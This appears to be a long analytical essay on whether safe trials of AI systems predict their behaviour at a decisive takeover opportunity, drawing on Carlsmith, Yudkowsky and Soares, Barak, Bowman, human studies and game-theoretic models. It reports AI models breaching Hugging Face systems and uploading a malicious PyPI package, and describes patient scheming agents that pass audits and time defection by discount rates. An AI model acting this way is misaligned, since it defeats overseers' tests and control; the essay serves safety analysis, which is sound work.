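People can still learn from lesser failures, for instance by catching an AI in a failed takeover attempt, and they sometimes get difficult things right the first time. The first Moon landing worked because engineers had learned enough in similar but less dangerous conditions. Apollo 10 had flown most of the descent two months earlier, and conditions at the Moon were the same whether or not the astronauts meant to land. An AI, however, may behave differently once a real takeover is possible. Carlsmith sees this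 as the core of the worry, and it is separate from the claim that a critical try will come.

He also warns that people may not know when the first critical try is happening, and that surviving it wouldn't end the danger, because the next AI may be more powerful. There may be no clear first try, only a series of AIs with steadily better odds of defecting successfully. In his view, a developer who relies on an AI being *unable* to do something catastrophic is also making a critical try, one that depends on a claim about the AI's abilities.

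### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the best-known version of the pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, divides AI development at the point where a superintelligence, or a group of them, could kill everyone if it preferred to. Before that point, developers can run tests and survive the failures. After it, their methods have to work under conditions in which nobody has tested them.

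Their example is a co-worker called Bob whom somebody is thinking of making dictator of the country. Bob could first serve as mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople were watching and could throw him out. His good conduct there says little about what he would do with an army. (Carlsmith calls the corresponding demand on AI developers "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*.)

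Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a good enough theory of how an AI thinks could in principle bridge the gap. Developers might use it to predict what the AI would do when it saw a real chance to take over, and to recreate that state in the laboratory. But nobody would have tested the theory in the real situation, and the AI may have changed a great deal on its way to superintelligence. They compare this to using Newtonian mechanics to plan a delivery at close to the speed of light. Newton's theory had been enormously successful, and only small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, hinted that it would fail. They also think that having several superintelligences police one another just moves the problem to that scheme, which would also have to work the first time.

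This is a good argument that developers will have to generalize from safe cases to an untested one, but it doesn't establish that they will fail. One of Barak's readers made this point by saying that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Many American appliances would burn out on Australia's 230-volt supply, but people can take a hairdryer abroad safely because they know which difference matters and how to adjust for it. For Yudkowsky and Soares to be right, AI developers must lack comparable knowledge, and the ability to win must change an AI's behaviour in ways earlier work hasn't prepared them for.

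Another reader replied that the relevant difference is already obvious, because an AI that can confidently take over has a reason to defect that a weaker one mostly lacks. This reply is strong if the AI is misaligned and patient. If the AI doesn't want to take over, gaining the ability to do so may change very little.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why they expect such a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study and the first ones powerful enough to be a point of no return. He argues that if abilities grow smoothly, aligning AI step by step could remain useful. That is reasonable, but behaviour can change abruptly even when ability doesn't. In the discussion of Barak's essay, one participant imagined an AI whose estimate of its own chances of success rises by one percentage point a day until it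 acts at about 23%. Until then, it looks safe. People watching it would have had more time than if its power had jumped overnight, but no more warning.

### Many shots, all of which people could miss

Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects people to have many chances to learn. In his version of the story, many generations of Bob start as interns, become junior and then senior staff, and perhaps go on to govern a real town and then a province. For the danger to remain hidden, they would all have to conceal their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. He finds it unlikely that one model would develop covert aims, care only about taking over the world, and wait for a model several generations later to do it.

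Barak also objects to treating AI as a single actor. There would be many copies from several companies, and some might be detected even if every one had correctly calculated whether an escape was worth the risk. If misalignment is getting worse, he expects people to see increasingly large failures long before extinction is possible. But he thinks humanity could have many chances to solve the problem and fail each time.

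Barak allows that a decisive opportunity may arise. If AIs became deeply integrated into the world's infrastructure and all suddenly turned malicious, he thinks they could do an arbitrary amount of damage, quite possibly up to human extinction. In Carlsmith's terms, that would be a coordination or short-term correlation advantage. Barak disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mostly about how much people will have learned by then.

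The incidents of 2026 fit his forecast reasonably well. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. In both cases people found out and could respond. The incidents are weaker evidence that people would notice a schemer, because a model waiting for a better opportunity would avoid leaving such traces.

Ryan Greenblatt raised a version of this problem in the discussion of Barak's essay. In his scenario, schemers above some level of ability X can reliably hide, but AIs can take over only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could catch and study only the schemers below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. Schemers just below X would be more informative, but researchers would often miss them and couldn't tell whether a new method had stopped the scheming or improved the hiding. Greenblatt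 called the scenario relatively pessimistic but not implausible, and he broadly agreed with Barak that researchers will probably be able to study scheming in advance.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project agreed that progress would be fairly continuous, but he expected it to be too fast for the most useful kind of warning, in which an AI takes over its company's data centre and gets caught. If this happened repeatedly before any AI could win, he would expect people to have several chances to learn how to control systems that powerful. Others doubted that companies would use these chances. One described a cycle in which a company patches a fault just enough to make the model usable, which leaves misalignment that is harder to detect, and then builds a more capable model.

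*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives a reason to expect progress to help. Each generation of AI only has to align a slightly more capable successor, so no system ever has to align one vastly smarter than itself, though keeping every step small has its own drawbacks. The outcome depends on how the risk changes from one generation to the next. If each handover had an independent 95% chance of going well, ten in a row would succeed about 60% of the time. If the risk started at 5% and halved with each generation, the chance of success would stay at about 90% no matter how many generations followed. The optimistic argument requires something like the second pattern, in which alignment methods improve faster than the problem gets harder.

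The philosopher William MacAskill questioned the pessimists' confidence. Responding to *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he noted that their considered view is that present work is insufficient rather than irrelevant. He asked how they can be so sure it is insufficient, especially if AIs close to human level help with it and control measures provide extra time. This confidence seems to be the weakest point in the case for near-certain doom. MacAskill's objection is less reassuring to anyone who thinks a much smaller chance of doom is reason enough to stop, and he himself puts the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10%.

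### Putting up bumpers

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, proposes a plan for learning from failures. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model as well as they can and audit it several times along the way, using many methods at once, including studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again. Once the model appears aligned, they deploy it but keep monitoring, and if serious warning signs appear, they go back to looking for the cause.

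Bowman hopes that half a dozen largely independent checks, none of which he expects to be reliable alone, would together catch any dangerous model of roughly human-expert ability. If each check missed 30% of dangerous models and their misses were unrelated, only about 0.07% would get past all six. But if one dangerous model in 20 could recognize audits well enough to defeat every check, at least 5% would get through. So the signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 often treated its audits as tests are a concern for the whole plan, though they don't show that it was hiding anything.

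The plan relies on retraining producing a model that passes within a reasonably small number of attempts, and on that model being very likely to be aligned. The more attempts fail, the less likely a model that passes is to be aligned, because repeated attempts can select for models that evade the checks. Suppose the checks pass every safe model and 5% of dangerous ones. If half of all training attempts produce a dangerous model, about 5% of the models that pass will be dangerous. If 99% of attempts do, about 83% will be. Bowman thinks developers with an excellent set of checks might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three checks, a handful of repetitions could be too many.

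When he wrote, he knew of essentially no case in which a model had become misaligned on its own in a way that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. OpenAI's later trouble with its long-running model partly tests that optimism. The evaluations missed the problem, but monitored use by staff caught it, as the later bumpers are meant to do.

Bowman expects the plan to stop working for AIs that reason substantially better than people, because they may get around the checks in ways no human tester would think of. He hopes that by then, AIs of about human-expert level will be doing much of the safety research and can help find something better. If the audits were wrong about those AIs, the AIs could sabotage the research meant to align their successors.

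## Why a safe trial leaves out the case that matters

The bookkeeping firm could find out whether its agent would steal $20 million by giving it sole control of $20 million and waiting. No sensible firm would do this, because a failed test would cost as much as the theft itself. Applied to a decisive opportunity, the same thought becomes a short argument:

1. People should run a trial only if they could tolerate its worst outcome.
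2. The worst outcome of giving an AI a decisive opportunity is intolerable, because if the AI takes it, nobody can undo the result or correct the AI afterwards.
3. So no acceptable trial contains a decisive opportunity.
4. Wide access to the world may eventually give an AI such an opportunity.
5. So anyone who grants that access on the strength of a trial is assuming that the AI's conduct will carry over to a situation the trial left out.

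In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith calls the resulting problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental difficulty in giving an advanced AI safe motives. In machine learning, generalization means how a system behaves on inputs that differ from its training inputs. Carlsmith uses "input" to cover everything about the AI's situation, including its history and the tools it can reach. An input is safe if it gives the AI no real option of catastrophic defection, and dangerous if it gives the AI such an option with a non-trivial chance of success. Developers can train and test on safe inputs and learn from every failure, but the AI's safe behavior has to carry over to dangerous inputs on the first try.

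### How well the premises hold up

Requiring a trial's worst outcome to be tolerable is too strict. People accept the risk of a terrible outcome if it is unlikely enough and the benefit is large, as test pilots and volunteers in drug trials do when they risk death. Suppose developers would accept a one-in-a-million chance of permanently losing control of an AI. They could then offer a decisive opportunity to an AI if they were 99.9999% sure it would decline, but they would learn little from the trial. If they were only 95% sure, they could learn a lot, but the risk would be too high to justify the trial. The argument therefore still works if developers may accept a small risk of a terrible outcome for a large benefit.

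A decisive opportunity has, by definition, an intolerable worst outcome, so anyone who disputes this step has to argue that no such opportunity will arise. The argument rules out trials only at the highest stakes, because the worst outcome of a lesser temptation is often tolerable. A firm with $100 million in the bank could survive losing $1 million, so it could let the agent handle that much and learn something about how the agent behaves around serious money.

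The line between safe and dangerous inputs doesn't coincide with the line between testing and release. Carlsmith points out that a training environment is already dangerous if it gives an AI a real chance to copy itself out, whereas an AI in everyday use may meet only safe inputs if strong oversight blocks everything else. A developer can therefore run a dangerous trial by accident. Two inputs can also look the same to the AI and differ only in whether anybody is watching. Its conduct on the watched input is then good evidence about the unwatched one, for as long as it can't tell them apart. (Staged opportunities try to exploit this.)

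Carlsmith adds that there are fewer safe inputs as AI improves. An exceptionally persuasive AI might be dangerous to talk to at any length, and one that can break through most computer security might be dangerous to run on ordinary machines. In the extreme case, developers couldn't study a new level of ability at all before it exposed them to an AI with catastrophic options.

The argument allows that good conduct in trials may carry over to real opportunities. It requires good conduct only on the dangerous inputs the AI will actually meet, not on every one imaginable. If an AI declines its first real chance to take over, that is some evidence of how it will act at the next, although a misaligned AI might also decline because it expects a better chance later.

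### Waiting, and changing without a plan

An agent can behave well in trials and still misbehave when the stakes are higher, because it is scheming and will wait for a better opportunity if the odds and payoffs make waiting worthwhile. A firm might train its agent on small invoices, see that it also handles the payroll well, and conclude that it would look after the company's reserves. This kind of inference is usually sensible, but the good payroll work is much weaker evidence if the agent wants to get at the reserves and knows that the firm can safely test it on invoices and payroll but not on them.

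An agent can also be sincere throughout the trial, with no plan to defect, and still behave differently when it has a decisive opportunity. In a talk at the University of Texas at Austin, Carlsmith (2025) compared this with a person who sincerely believes he would never do anything corrupt as president, and then becomes president. The agent may have learned a narrower rule than its developers supposed. For example, it may never steal because it won't break a physical lock, but have no objection to breaking electronic ones. Or its restraint might depend on a mistaken belief, as with someone who behaves well for fear of divine punishment and later loses his faith.

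Developers can do more about sincere agents than about agents that are waiting to defect. A sincere agent that would change when the opportunity came has no reason to hide anything beforehand, so it won't try to defeat tests that might expose it, as a waiting agent will. Developers could find the weakness about locks by putting an electronic lock in front of something worthless. The agent's own assurances wouldn't help much, since it doesn't know what it would do.

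A jump in ability makes both problems worse. Carlsmith would like developers to make an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then study the new version at length before giving it any. He compares giving a kind and honest person the chance to kill you and take your money with giving them the same chance after they have taken a new intelligence-enhancing drug. His advice is good but hard to follow with an agent that learns on the job, because it may become more capable after it gets access to dangerous options.

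### What 1,000 clean tasks prove

The bookkeeping firm's trial made its agent look slightly more likely to be hostile. A second set of made-up numbers shows why more testing of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose developers think an agent has a 90% chance of being aligned, a 5% chance of being careless, and a 5% chance of being patient. A careless agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each task. A patient agent wants to defect but will do nothing wrong until it gets a decisive opportunity. Suppose the agent then completes 1,000 tasks without a mistake.

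| Type of agent | Before the trial | Chance of 1,000 clean tasks | After 100 clean tasks | After 1,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90% | 100% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| Careless | 5% | 0.004% | 1.9% | 0.0002% |
| Patient | 5% | 100% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

As in the earlier example, the clean record nearly rules out carelessness. The odds of an aligned agent over a patient one stay at 18 to 1, so the probability that the agent is patient would still be 5.3% after a million clean tasks.

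Perfect patience is a strong assumption. If the would-be defector gave itself away once in 1,000 tasks on average, the clean run would cut the chance that the agent is a defector to 2%. If it gave itself away once in 10,000 tasks, that chance would only fall to 4.8%. Well-meaning agents also make mistakes. Suppose an aligned agent slips once in 2,000 tasks, while a patient defector never slips because it has more to lose and takes more care. A spotless record should then raise the developers' estimate of the chance that the agent is a defector to 8.4%.

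In the table, the aligned group also includes agents that mean well now but would change when given a decisive opportunity, without ever having planned to. Suppose they account for 10 of the 90 percentage points that the developers assigned to alignment. These agents pass the trial every time, so their share rises from 10% to 10.5%. When the patient agents are added, there is nearly a one-in-six chance that the agent would take a decisive opportunity, even after 1,000 tasks without a fault.

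### The rule of three

The bookkeeping firm's upper limit of three serious faults per 10,000 tasks was an example of the statistical rule of three. If *n* independent tries have produced no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This limit is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of a clean run, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is exactly 5%. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is roughly −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. A trial of 1,000 clean tasks therefore gives an upper limit of 0.3%.

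Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because surgeons might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe when none of their patients has come to harm yet. After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon should still allow for a complication rate of up to 3%. The rule is given for samples above 30, but it is already close at 30, where it gives 10% and the exact answer is 9.5%.

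But a hundred uneventful hernia repairs are very weak evidence about the safety of heart transplants. The rule requires independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains, so it applies only to situations like those in the sample. For an agent on trial, it is disputed whether the probability of defecting is constant. The patient agent's chance of defecting is zero on every small payment and close to one at a decisive opportunity. Its 1,000 tasks aren't independent either, because a single policy of waiting determines its behavior on all of them.

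The count also includes only the failures that somebody noticed. If the firm's accountant catches one fault in ten, an upper limit of 0.3% on the faults she catches means the actual rate could be as high as 3%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper about events that could happen but haven't yet, warns that using a cautious-looking upper limit in later decisions can backfire. If the firm treats the upper limit of 0.3% as the chance that its agent will steal $20 million, it expects to lose $60,000. With the 5.3% from the table, it expects to lose more than $1 million. The paper recommends being "candid" rather than conservative, which means putting everything one knows into the starting probabilities and keeping the full range of uncertainty in the calculation.

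The developers should admit that the 5.3% figure comes almost entirely from the 5% they started with. They can lower that figure only with a different kind of evidence, perhaps about how training shaped the agent or about its internal workings.

### A friend with a gun

People routinely trust one another with opportunities they haven't tested, as when they have a friend to stay, and that trust can be reasonable without a direct test. Carlsmith is quite confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. In the version of the example in Carlsmith's talk, he hands Bob a gun and remains confident.

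Carlsmith says his confidence comes from Bob's past behaviour, from what people have learned about human beings in general, and perhaps from some insight from his own mind. He also mentions that Bob doesn't want to go to prison. A decisive opportunity would remove that last reason, because nobody would be left to punish the defector. Most people would probably still trust Bob with a gun even if he were sure to go unpunished, but they would be relying entirely on his character.

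There is also a lot of evidence about cases like Bob's, even though Bob himself is untested. Millions of people own guns, and very few of them shoot their friends. Nobody has comparable figures for AIs with a decisive opportunity to defect. The closest human comparison might be people who have had the chance to seize a country, and their record is much less reassuring.

Carlsmith answers that developers can study an AI far more closely than anyone studies a friend. They can quickly and cheaply test it in an enormous number of safe situations, work out exactly what triggers any bad behaviour, and repeat this after each change to its training. He imagines a button that displays a summary of the AI's conduct across everything people can safely test. He thinks it may not be very hard to reach the point where people trust an AI of roughly human ability to turn down world domination more than they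 would trust a person to do so.

That is plausible, but it is a low standard, and Carlsmith himself doesn't think anyone should offer a human being that option. The button would also show only what the AI does in situations people can safely test, so an AI that was waiting for a decisive opportunity to defect could still look excellent.

### Football fans and a forbidden button

Carlsmith also gives an example where tests on some groups predict behaviour towards another. Suppose developers can't train or test their AI on conversations with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They would still have little trouble making sure it doesn't start worshipping the spaghetti monster the first time it talks to a fan.

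Worshipping the spaghetti monster is arbitrary, but power is useful for almost any purpose, so Carlsmith changes the example. Throughout training and testing, the AI has access to a button that would give it more computing power and help with most of its tasks. The developers train it to work without pressing the button. They also leave fans of some other teams, such as the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills, out of the training, then check whether the AI leaves the button alone the first time it meets each group. If it does, and isn't trying to mislead anyone, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

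This conclusion is surely right, but the number of groups tested doesn't justify it. After three successes with groups drawn at random, the developers could be 95% confident only that fewer than 63% of all groups would set the AI off. Even after success with the fans of all 31 other teams in the league, the limit would be about 9%. The example is convincing because we already know that nothing about Dolphins fans would make extra computing power more attractive to the AI.

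A decisive opportunity to defect differs from a trial task because the AI has more to gain by defecting. Carlsmith acknowledges that developers can study harmless versions of the ways power corrupts, but that these may miss part of what matters about the dangerous version. He isn't sure there is any principled way around this, and suspects that developers will always have to step into the unknown to some degree.

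Developers could bring the example closer to the real problem by testing the AI on larger buttons instead of new groups of fans. They would train it to leave small amounts of power alone and then see whether it also leaves larger amounts alone. This is the idea behind raising the stakes gradually. The developers would still have to stop at the largest button they could safely let the AI press.

### If the AI isn't hiding anything

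Carlsmith thinks the step from safe to dangerous inputs is much easier if the AI isn't deceiving anyone. Suppose an AI reliably follows instructions on safe inputs, and its developers know it isn't behaving well just to mislead them. It might still have a weakness that only a new option would bring out. But the AI isn't trying to hide the weakness, so the developers can look for it by studying how the AI handles other changes that are safe to test. They can also get the AI to help with the research.

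Carlsmith takes the point further in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, where he replies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that training will leave AIs with strange and inhuman motives. He compares choosing a picture of a cat from a set of pictures with choosing, from a set of possible actions, one that fits a common-sense reading of some instructions. Image classifiers often cope well with pictures unlike those in their training, even though they process images in ways people don't and can fall for doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person. Similarly, an AI with odd motives might be reliable enough at turning down opportunities to defect, so its motives wouldn't have to be exactly right.

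For decisive opportunities, "reliably enough" is a very high standard. An agent with an independent 99.9% chance of refusing each one would have about a 63% chance of taking at least one of the first thousand. Carlsmith agrees that AI needs far higher standards than image classification. He also argues that if a few copies of an AI went wrong on unusual inputs, people could use the rest to help deal with them. That should work well for lapses that people can contain, but by definition nobody can contain the outcome of a decisive one. Although Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, he says it is extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to refuse power.

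The larger difficulty is showing that the AI isn't deceiving anyone, since a deceptive AI that is patient passes the same trials as an honest one. Carlsmith thinks ruling out deception is probably the hardest step of the whole problem. Researchers can study the ingredients of scheming separately, such as an AI's awareness of its own situation or its concern for what happens after the current task. They can also deliberately train a model to scheme and see which methods detect it. These methods might not work on a scheming AI that nobody meant to create, but researchers testing them can fail and try again without great risk.

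If such a method ruled out patient agents, a clean trial would be worth much more. With the earlier numbers, the developers would still face about an 11% chance that the agent would change without having planned to, but they could look for that weakness without worrying that the agent was hiding it.

### Splitting a jackpot

In *Split or Steal?*, the economists van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) used the British television game show *Golden Balls* to study whether people behave differently as the stakes rise. Each episode begins with four strangers, who vote out two of their number. A largely random draw then sets the jackpot. The last two contestants talk briefly before each secretly chooses to split or steal. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant who cares only about the money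 never does worse by stealing.

The data cover 574 finalists in 287 episodes. The average jackpot was £13,416, and about half the jackpots were worth more than three months of median British earnings. Overall, 52.8% of the finalists chose to split. Among the 94 playing for £500 or less, 73.4% did. The rate fell to around 45% for larger jackpots, with no clear further decline above about £1,500. One finalist took all of the largest jackpot, £100,150.

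Nearly all of these people played for only one jackpot (a few losing finalists came back for a second chance), so the low-stakes and high-stakes figures mostly come from different people. But chance mostly determined the size of the jackpots, so the contestants at each level should be roughly comparable. For the rate to fall from 73% to 45%, at least 28 people in every 100 must be willing to split a small jackpot and steal a large one. That is nearly four in ten of those who would pass a trial at £500.

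Because of this levelling-off, a test at £1,500 would have predicted behaviour at £50,000 quite well, so a trial doesn't always have to match the real stakes. Earlier experiments had mostly found that the size of the stakes made little difference to cooperation, even at several months' wages.

Whether contestants saw a sum as small also depended on the setting. A few hundred pounds is a lot for an experiment on cooperation, but van den Assem and colleagues think contestants treated it as "peanuts" because they could have been playing for so much more. In the early episodes, doubling the largest *possible* jackpot raised cooperation by more than 12 percentage points, even after allowing for the actual jackpot. The effect disappeared in later episodes, perhaps because contestants knew what to expect from watching the show. If an AI made similar comparisons, it might see a trial worth $1 million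 as trivial beside the access it expected to get later.

Being on television may have affected the results. Some contestants may have split to avoid looking greedy, and others may have stolen to avoid looking foolish. A contestant who expected the other player to steal could also split and look generous without giving up any money.

### Handing in a wallet

A much larger experiment, reported in *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), found the opposite pattern. Research assistants took 17,303 "lost" wallets to banks, theatres, post offices, hotels and police stations in 355 cities across 40 countries. The assistant told an employee at the counter that he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's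 email address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45 in local currency. The researchers waited 100 days to see who would write to the owner.

Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. Across those countries, employees reported 46% of the wallets without money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger one.

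Most people didn't expect this. When the researchers asked 299 people to predict the American results, the average guess fell from 73% for an empty wallet to 55% for one with $94.15, and only 18% correctly predicted a rise. A group of 279 leading academic economists did somewhat better. Their average guess fell only from 69% to 66%, and 29% of them predicted a rise. The intuition that bigger temptations produce worse conduct can therefore be badly wrong, and it is the same intuition that makes the stakes gap seem obvious.

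Cohn and colleagues found little sign that fear of punishment explained the result, since neither security cameras nor the presence of other people accounted for it. In the three countries where they compared wallets with and without a key, employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet that had one. A key is useful only to its owner, so this suggests that employees cared about the owner. In surveys, people also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. A larger sum therefore increased both the temptation and the discomfort of seeing oneself as a thief, and the discomfort seems to have grown faster over the amounts tested.

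Counting emails is an imperfect measure of honesty, because an employee might keep a wallet safe for its owner and never write an email. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one replication, with a mixed outcome. In that replication, carried out in China, employees wrote emails about as often as in the original study, but they kept many more of the wallets safe than the original figures suggested.

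The wallet and game show results may not conflict. At the exchange rate of the time, $94.15 was about £54, which is less than nearly every jackpot on *Golden Balls*. The same people might become more honest as the sum rises from nothing to £50 and less cooperative as it rises from £500 to £1,500. The acts also differ morally, because keeping a stranger's wallet is theft, whereas stealing on the show was a legal move in a game where people often lied and nobody seemed to hold it against them.

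### From people to AI

Neither study transfers directly to AI. The wallet result seems to depend on people's reluctance to think of themselves as thieves, and nobody knows whether an AI has anything equivalent. It might, since language models learn from human writing and reproduce much human behaviour. But they could as easily have learned to behave like the contestants as like the employees.

People also vary in a way that copies of a model may not. About 45% of contestants split large jackpots, while others stole. A million copies of one model share their weights, so most of them might make the same choice if they meet similar opportunities. In a varied population, an honest majority can restrain the rest, but a developer who trusts a model can't count on that.

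The studies didn't test patience either. No contestant split a small jackpot to get a chance at a larger one, and no hotel receptionist returned a wallet to gain control of the safe. None of the opportunities was decisive, because a contestant who stole £100,000 still had to live among people who had seen it on television, and an employee who kept the cash was still subject to the law.

Researchers have started to vary the stakes for AI agents directly. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 points and the cooperator gets 0. Two cooperators get 6 each, and two defectors get 2 each. The researchers then multiply every payoff by the same number,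 which changes the size of the stakes but not the best strategy. With a multiplier of 0.1, for example, the 10 becomes 1 and the 6 becomes 0.6.

They ran this design on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all much weaker than current models. The design neatly separates the size of a temptation from the structure of the game, but the points are only numbers in a prompt. A model that wins 10 points can't do anything with them, so its choices may reflect how people write about such games more than what it would do with real power.

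## Whether raising the stakes gradually exposes a bad agent

The bookkeeping firm could move from $200 bills to the whole payment system gradually, raising the agent's limit by 10% at a time, to $220, then $242 and so on, and checking the accounts at every stage. A dishonest agent might be tempted to steal one of these sums and get caught while the firm could still afford the loss, or it might keep waiting for the next increase. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly in the context of lenders and business partners, and they can say fairly precisely when a bad agent will wait.

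### Friends, enemies and growing loans

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a player who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. In his models, players can become credible only through a record of reliable behaviour, not through promises. In one version, as Hua and Watson explain in *Starting small in project choice* (2022), one player chooses the size of a loan each period, and the other, who may be a friend or an enemy, either invests the money or defaults. The loans gradually grow, so an enemy can profit by acting like a friend for a while. Sobel also worked out when it is profitable to exploit the resulting reputation. In another version, chance sets the stakes afresh each period, so an enemy who draws a small stake has a reason to stay honest and hope for a bigger one.

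Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) studies partners who set the stakes of their relationship together but decide separately whether to cooperate or betray. Neither knows whether the other is a good type, with whom lasting cooperation is possible, or a bad type who will eventually betray. In the model, stakes rise and types separate faster when both partners are uncertain about each other than when only one is. A developer testing an AI is probably closer to the slower, one-sided case, since the AI's motives are the main unknown. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999), shows that two good partners can always build a lasting relationship by starting small, however pessimistic they are about each other at first. In the most efficient arrangements, bad types also reveal themselves quickly.

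The model in *Starting small in project choice* is the closest to a trial deployment. In each period, a principal chooses a level of trust between 0 and 1, and an agent then cooperates or betrays. If the agent cooperates, both earn a payment. If it betrays, it takes a larger gain, the principal suffers a loss, and the relationship ends. All of these amounts are proportional to the level of trust. Only the agent knows how much betrayal is worth to it. A good agent values betrayal so little that it would rather cooperate forever at a steady level, while a bad agent must betray eventually.

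Hua and Watson focus on the outcomes that still hold if the principal can revise her plans along the way. In these outcomes, trust starts low and rises to its maximum. Every bad agent betrays the principal as trust rises, the most tempted first, and good agents never do. The principal benefits from the arrangement no matter how common bad agents are.

One problem with raising the stakes gradually to close the stakes gap is that the least tempted bad agents betray last, when the stakes are highest. A lender can write off a few large defaults at the end of a profitable programme, but a developer can't do the same if the last betrayal is decisive.

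### When waiting pays

Whether an agent defects now or waits depends on how fast the stakes grow and how much it discounts later gains. Suppose a defection ends the relationship, and the agent's gain from it grows by a factor *g* at each stage. The agent values a gain at the next stage at a fraction δ, its discount factor, of the same gain today. With δ = 0.9, for example, $100 at the next stage is worth $90 now. If defecting today is worth *G*, defecting at the next stage is worth δ*gG*. The agent defects today only if *G* is greater than δ*gG*, and it waits whenever *g* is greater than 1/δ.

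With δ = 0.9, the threshold 1/δ is about 1.11. If stakes grow by 5% per stage, the next stage is worth 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 of today's gain, so the agent defects at once. If they grow by 50%, the next stage is worth 1.35 times today's gain, so the agent waits. The table gives more examples. Its third column assumes that stakes rise as fast as they can without giving the agent a reason to wait, and its last column assumes that the agent expects one large jump.

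| Discount factor per stage (δ) | Fastest growth that doesn't reward waiting | Stages needed to raise stakes a billionfold | Stages worth waiting for a single millionfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 30 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 93 | 61 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 197 | 131 |
| 0.99 | 1% | about 2,060 | about 1,370 |

A developer who used this rule would need more than 16 years to complete 197 stages if each stage lasted a month. Shorter stages wouldn't help, because an agent that discounts by 10% a month discounts by only about 2.4% a week. The developer could then raise the limit every week, but by much smaller amounts, so the whole process would still take 16 years.

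The last column matters more for trials as companies run them now. An agent compares today's gain with every later opportunity it expects, not just the next one. Suppose the firm raises its limit from $200 by 5% a stage for 60 stages, to about $3,700, and then gives the agent a payment system holding $20 million. At the first stage, an agent with δ = 0.9 can steal $200 or wait to steal the $20 million, which it values at about $36,000 today. So it waits through all 60 stages, and the firm learns nothing about its motives from its honesty. Raising the limit gradually exposes this agent only if no big jump follows within the agent's horizon.

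Under this rule, a small difference in patience can also move defection from the first stage straight to the last. If stakes grow by 10% a stage, an agent with δ = 0.90 defects at the first stage, because 0.90 × 1.10 = 0.99, which is less than 1. An agent with δ = 0.92 waits until the last stage, because 0.92 × 1.10 = 1.012, which is more than 1. A developer who slightly underestimates an agent's patience may therefore expect early defection from one that will wait until the last stage, when it has the most to gain.

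### Pay, detection and other things the rule leaves out

An agent that waits usually gets something in the meantime. A dishonest clerk draws a salary while he plans his theft, which gives him another reason to put it off. Hua and Watson include this pay in their version of the rule, where the agent is indifferent between betraying now and at the next stage if

α[k]*x* = Δα[k] + δα[k+1]*x*

Here α[k] is the level of trust at stage *k*, *x* is the agent's gain from betrayal at full trust, and Δ is its pay for one stage of cooperation at full trust. Rearranging gives the largest growth factor per stage that doesn't reward waiting, (1 − Δ/*x*)/δ. For example, if a theft is worth 20 times the honest pay at the same stage and δ is 0.9, the limit on growth falls from 11% to about 5.6% per stage. Raising the stakes a billionfold would then take around 383 stages instead of 197.

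For an agent that values theft at ten times its honest pay, the limit on growth is zero. An agent that values theft at that much or less would never steal while the stakes stayed level, so it counts as good in the model. One that values theft at eleven times its pay is bad, but it will wait if the stakes grow by more than about 1% a stage. The mildly tempted bad agents are the hardest to expose. In one of Hua and Watson's worked examples, the bad agents' gains from betrayal are spread evenly between about 11.5 and 30 times one period's pay, and δ is about 0.905. By their equation, raising the stakes by 3% a period would make every agent above about 14.7 betray at once. The rest, roughly one bad agent in six, would wait until the stakes reached the top level.

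It isn't clear what would count as a reward for an AI. An agent that cares about high ratings from its reviewers gets them every day it behaves well, but one that only wants control of the world may gain nothing from matching receipts except the chance to keep doing it.

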